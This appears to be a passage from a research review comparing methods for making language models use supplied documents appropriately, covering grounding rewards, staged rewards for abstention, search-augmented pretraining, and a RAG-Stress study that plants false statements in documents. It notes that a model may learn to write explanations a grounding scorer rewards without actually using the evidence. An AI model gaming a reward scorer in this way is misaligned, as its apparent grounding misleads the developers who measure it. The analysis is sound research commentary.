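For the grounding part of the reward, a separate model compares the reasoning with each section of the record. A section's score is the estimated probability that it implies the reasoning minus the estimated probability that it contradicts the reasoning. The reward uses only the score furthest from zero. If an examination note scores +0.9 and a scan report scores −0.8, the reward uses +0.9, although the average of the two is +0.05.

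After this training, Llama 3.2 3B's grounding score rose from 47.6 to 78.2 (maximum 100). Its diagnosis score, which combines the precision and recall of its top three diagnoses, rose from 37.0 to 54.5. Ordinary fine-tuning on example diagnoses had raised the diagnosis score to 49.1 but lowered the grounding score to 36.5, so, as with fact-checking, accuracy improved without better grounding.

The same grounding model supplies the reward and scores the result. Tamo and colleagues also use its scores to decide which correct answers are "evidence-based" and which wrong ones are "hallucinations", so these categories aren't an independent check. The diagnoses are better evidence of improvement because they were scored by similarity to the reference in training, but by a separate language model in the test.

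The difference matters in the legal test, which used 173 bar exam questions. After training, the share of Llama 3.1 8B's correct answers that counted as evidence-based rose from 32.8% to 67.6%. As a share of all its answers, evidence-based correct answers rose from 18.8% to 41.0%. Dividing the second pair of percentages by the first gives the model's accuracy, which rose only from about 57% to about 61%, or roughly six questions. Most of the improvement was therefore in how the grounding model scored the explanations. Llama may have learned to use the legal passages, or it may have learned to write explanations that the grounding model scores as evidence-based. Changing the passages and checking whether the answers change would help distinguish these possibilities.

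*GRACE* uses rules and annotated evidence instead of a grounding model. For each question, it builds prompts in which the necessary passages are present or in which distracting passages take their place. The number of passages stays the same, so the model can't tell that evidence is missing from a shorter list. The program then awards points in stages:

1. A response in the required format earns 0.5. Any other response earns nothing.
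2. The model earns 1 more for deciding correctly whether the passages are sufficient. If it decides wrongly, the scoring stops.
3. If the passages are sufficient, the model earns more when its quoted evidence and its answer overlap with the annotated ones.

A model that correctly labels the passages insufficient may still answer from memory, but that answer earns no points. If the leave sentence were missing, a guess of 25 would earn no more than stating that the handbook doesn't give the figure.

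The table shows how often models answered correctly when the necessary passages were present, and how often they abstained when any were missing. QASPER contains questions about research papers. ARENA and TrustAlign are earlier training methods.

| Model | QASPER: answered / abstained | HotpotQA: answered / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, before training | 78.8% / 42.2% | 89.5% / 60.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, staged reward | 74.3% / 74.9% | 91.6% / 66.2% |
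| Qwen3 4B, ARENA | 73.5% / 20.7% | 90.5% / 38.7% |
| Qwen3 4B, TrustAlign | 36.8% / 61.0% | 11.5% / 96.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 70.6% / 30.7% | 27.4% / 89.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, staged reward | 70.1% / 74.5% | 88.9% / 44.6% |

ARENA's reward does not account for missing evidence, and the model trained with it seldom abstained. On HotpotQA, the TrustAlign version refused nearly every question. The staged reward gave Qwen a better balance between answering and refusing, but it did not solve the problem for Llama. Before training, Llama refused too many HotpotQA questions, and afterwards it answered more than half of those it should have refused.

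Here fixed rules calculate the training reward, and a different scorer, a DeepSeek model, judges the test answers. However, the test counts a correct answer as a success even if it came from the model's memory rather than the evidence. The results therefore give stronger support for better decisions about when to answer than for greater use of the evidence. They also come from single training runs of small models.

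### Search results in pretraining

REAL and the two reward methods start with a model that has already learned to predict text from memory during pretraining, its main training stage. Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026), in *Search From the Start*, changed the pretraining itself. They had a small model insert search queries into ordinary documents at places where a search might help predict what comes next, such as between "Dante Alighieri was born in" and the date. A search engine then added results from a collection of 134 million web documents.

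The new model, QueryLM, was trained to predict the original text and the queries but not the search results. When a result contains Dante's date of birth, the model can predict the date by copying it, so it has less need to memorize the date. Ponkshe and colleagues trained versions with 400 million, 1.4 billion and 3.3 billion parameters. For each version, they also trained an ordinary model using the same amount of computing.

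They then fine-tuned both kinds of model on conversations that included many searches. Across eight question-answering benchmarks, QueryLM scored 26.2%, 36.0% and 39.4% at the three sizes, against 22.4%, 33.1% and 36.9% for the ordinary models. Fine-tuning on searches therefore did not fully make up for their absence from pretraining. Part of QueryLM's advantage came from writing better queries. When another model wrote the queries for both, QueryLM was still ahead at the two smaller sizes but behind at the largest.

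To test more directly how the models used search results, the researchers edited the results for 1,000 facts to support a wrong value, then measured the log probability of the true value minus that of the wrong one. Before fine-tuning, the false results lowered this margin by 1.24 for the 1.4-billion-parameter QueryLM and by 1.27 for the ordinary model. After fine-tuning, the drops were 1.68 and 1.07. Pretraining with search results did not by itself make the model more responsive to false evidence, but it seems to have made the later fine-tuning more effective.

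The tradeoff was lower closed-book accuracy for QueryLM before fine-tuning. On FreshQA, a set of questions that includes recent facts, the largest version answered 8.8% correctly without search, compared with 13.2% for the ordinary model. After fine-tuning, QueryLM scored higher in some comparisons and lower in others. One reason for the lower initial accuracy may be that search results took up part of QueryLM's training. At the largest size, it was trained on 64 billion tokens of original documents, while the ordinary model was trained on 99.8 billion.

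A smaller experiment suggests that the search results themselves also discourage memorization. The researchers trained two models with 360 million parameters on the same documents and queries. One received real search results, and the other received summaries that always contained the missing fact. Without any search results, the second model was much worse at predicting new documents, with a perplexity of 10.2 compared with 8.0. (Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.)

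Training on perfect summaries did not make the second model better at using real searches either. It answered 9.7% of single-fact questions correctly, compared with 12.2% for the model trained on real results, and it also did worse on questions that needed two facts. Training evidence that always contains the answer does little to teach a model how to handle a page that doesn't.

### Relevant, conflicting and irrelevant text

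Each of these studies tests its method mainly on the problem the method was designed for. *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, ACL 2026) makes a wider comparison, testing seven methods on three kinds of text: relevant text that supports the right answer, text that contradicts the model's memory, and irrelevant text. The methods include instructions, fine-tuning, methods related to context-aware decoding, and switching off the memory heads or context heads that Jin and colleagues had identified.

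Most of the methods had difficulty with all three kinds of passage. This is unsurprising, since many of them push the model in only one direction. For example, switching off memory heads should help a model use a passage that contradicts its memory, but it can do harm when the passage is irrelevant, because the model then needs its memory to answer.

Many of the methods also looked better on simple artificial examples than on realistic ones. In an artificial example, a model can copy the answer from a planted sentence, but with a real document it may have to infer the answer from indirect evidence. Success on artificial examples is therefore weak evidence that a method will help with a long report or a page of search results.

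### Strict and soft instructions

Instructions are the easiest way to change how far a model trusts the text it is given. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the downside of a stricter instruction. They changed a single statement in a passage so that it supported a wrong answer, then gave models the passage among other documents. The strict instruction told the model to treat the documents as the primary source of truth and to answer "even if the documents appear mistaken". The soft one let the model use the documents but told it to "prefer your own knowledge" if they contradicted well-known facts.

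The main measure is how often a model switched to the planted answer on questions it had answered correctly without documents. The study also measured accuracy on all questions when models were given unedited documents. The table shows results for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

| Systems | Planted answers, soft | Planted answers, strict | Change in accuracy with unedited documents, soft to strict |
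|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.9% | 15.9% | −0.6 points |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.3% | 20.3% | −2.5 points |
| Kimi K3 | 7.5% | 22.3% | +3.4 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10.4% | 22.5% | +1.1 points |
| Average of these and three other large models | 9.8% | 21.9% | −0.1 points |
| Average of four small open models | 24.5% | 37.0% | +0.5 points |
| Average of four search agents | 37.6% | 48.0% | −0.2 points |

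On average, the strict instruction raised the rate at which models adopted planted errors by 10.9 to 13.5 points, depending on the set of questions. An increase is unsurprising, since a model that gives the planted answer is following the instruction. The instruction also had almost no effect on average accuracy when the documents were right, which is more informative.

Still, the models could answer many of the questions in the accuracy figures without help, which could hide a benefit of the strict instruction. A separate test on 500 trivia questions measured accuracy on those that two small models had failed without documents. With accurate documents, Llama 3 8B answered 72.4% of these correctly under the soft instruction and 70.4% under the strict one. Qwen3 8B scored 72.9% and 73.0%. The strict instruction did not help even where the models needed the documents, and it made them adopt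 planted errors more often. The rate rose from 50.5% to 64.5% for Llama and from 54.2% to 63.8% for Qwen. The soft instruction probably didn't reduce accuracy because a model that can't answer a question unaided has no well-known fact to set against the text.

The low rates for the large models seem inconsistent with those of Jeripity Venkata, who found that GPT-5.5 followed a lone false sentence 98% of the time. In the main test of RAG-Stress, the false statement was part of a longer passage and came with other documents. The surrounding text may still have supported the true answer, so a model that used all of it could reasonably have kept that answer. Llama 3 8B adopted far more of the planted errors in the separate test, where the other passages contained neither answer, than in the main test. However, the two tests used different questions, and the separate test used a compressed version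 of the model.

The search agents, which were trained with reinforcement learning to use search engines, adopted the most planted errors. Even when told to prefer their own knowledge, they gave the planted answer to more than a third of the questions they had answered correctly without documents. Training that rewards a model for using search results may make it harder to reduce its reliance on them through instructions. But the agents also differ from the other systems in ways besides training, so this comparison can't establish the cause.

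The effect of the instructions doesn't depend on their exact wording. Zhou and colleagues tried two other versions of each on two models, and the strict versions still produced 8 to 12 points more planted answers. The strict instruction also increased planted answers on all fifteen systems when they answered medical exam questions in English and Chinese. A hospital that used it to make a model follow the hospital's documents would also make the model more likely to repeat an error in them.

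### One level of trust for every question

A fixed α, a training target and a standing instruction each set one level of trust for every question, but Sun and colleagues found that the right level depends on the task. The soft instruction suits RAG-Stress because its questions have well-established answers that the model already knows, while the strict one would suit a pharmacist checking a leaflet for misprints.

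A conditional instruction can do better than a fixed preference for one source. The soft instruction tells the model to override the documents only when they contradict well-known facts. One company's leave policy is not a well-known fact, so a model that applied the condition correctly would still answer 23 from the handbook. This requires the model to recognise that its own figure of 25 is only a guess about employers in general.

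Developers must also choose what to train a model to do when the text does not contain the answer. KAFT trains the model to fall back on memory, which suits general-knowledge questions, while REAL trains it to abstain, which suits questions about a particular company's leave policy. A model trained to follow only one of these rules would mishandle the other kind of question, even if it had learned to detect missing evidence well.

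To decide how much to trust a document for each question, a system would have to determine whether the user is asking about the document or about the world, and how reliable the document is. It can't determine either from how strongly the text influences the model. Context-aware decoding, for example, can amplify a misprint in a handbook as much as the correct figure, because both can shift the model's probabilities by the same amount.
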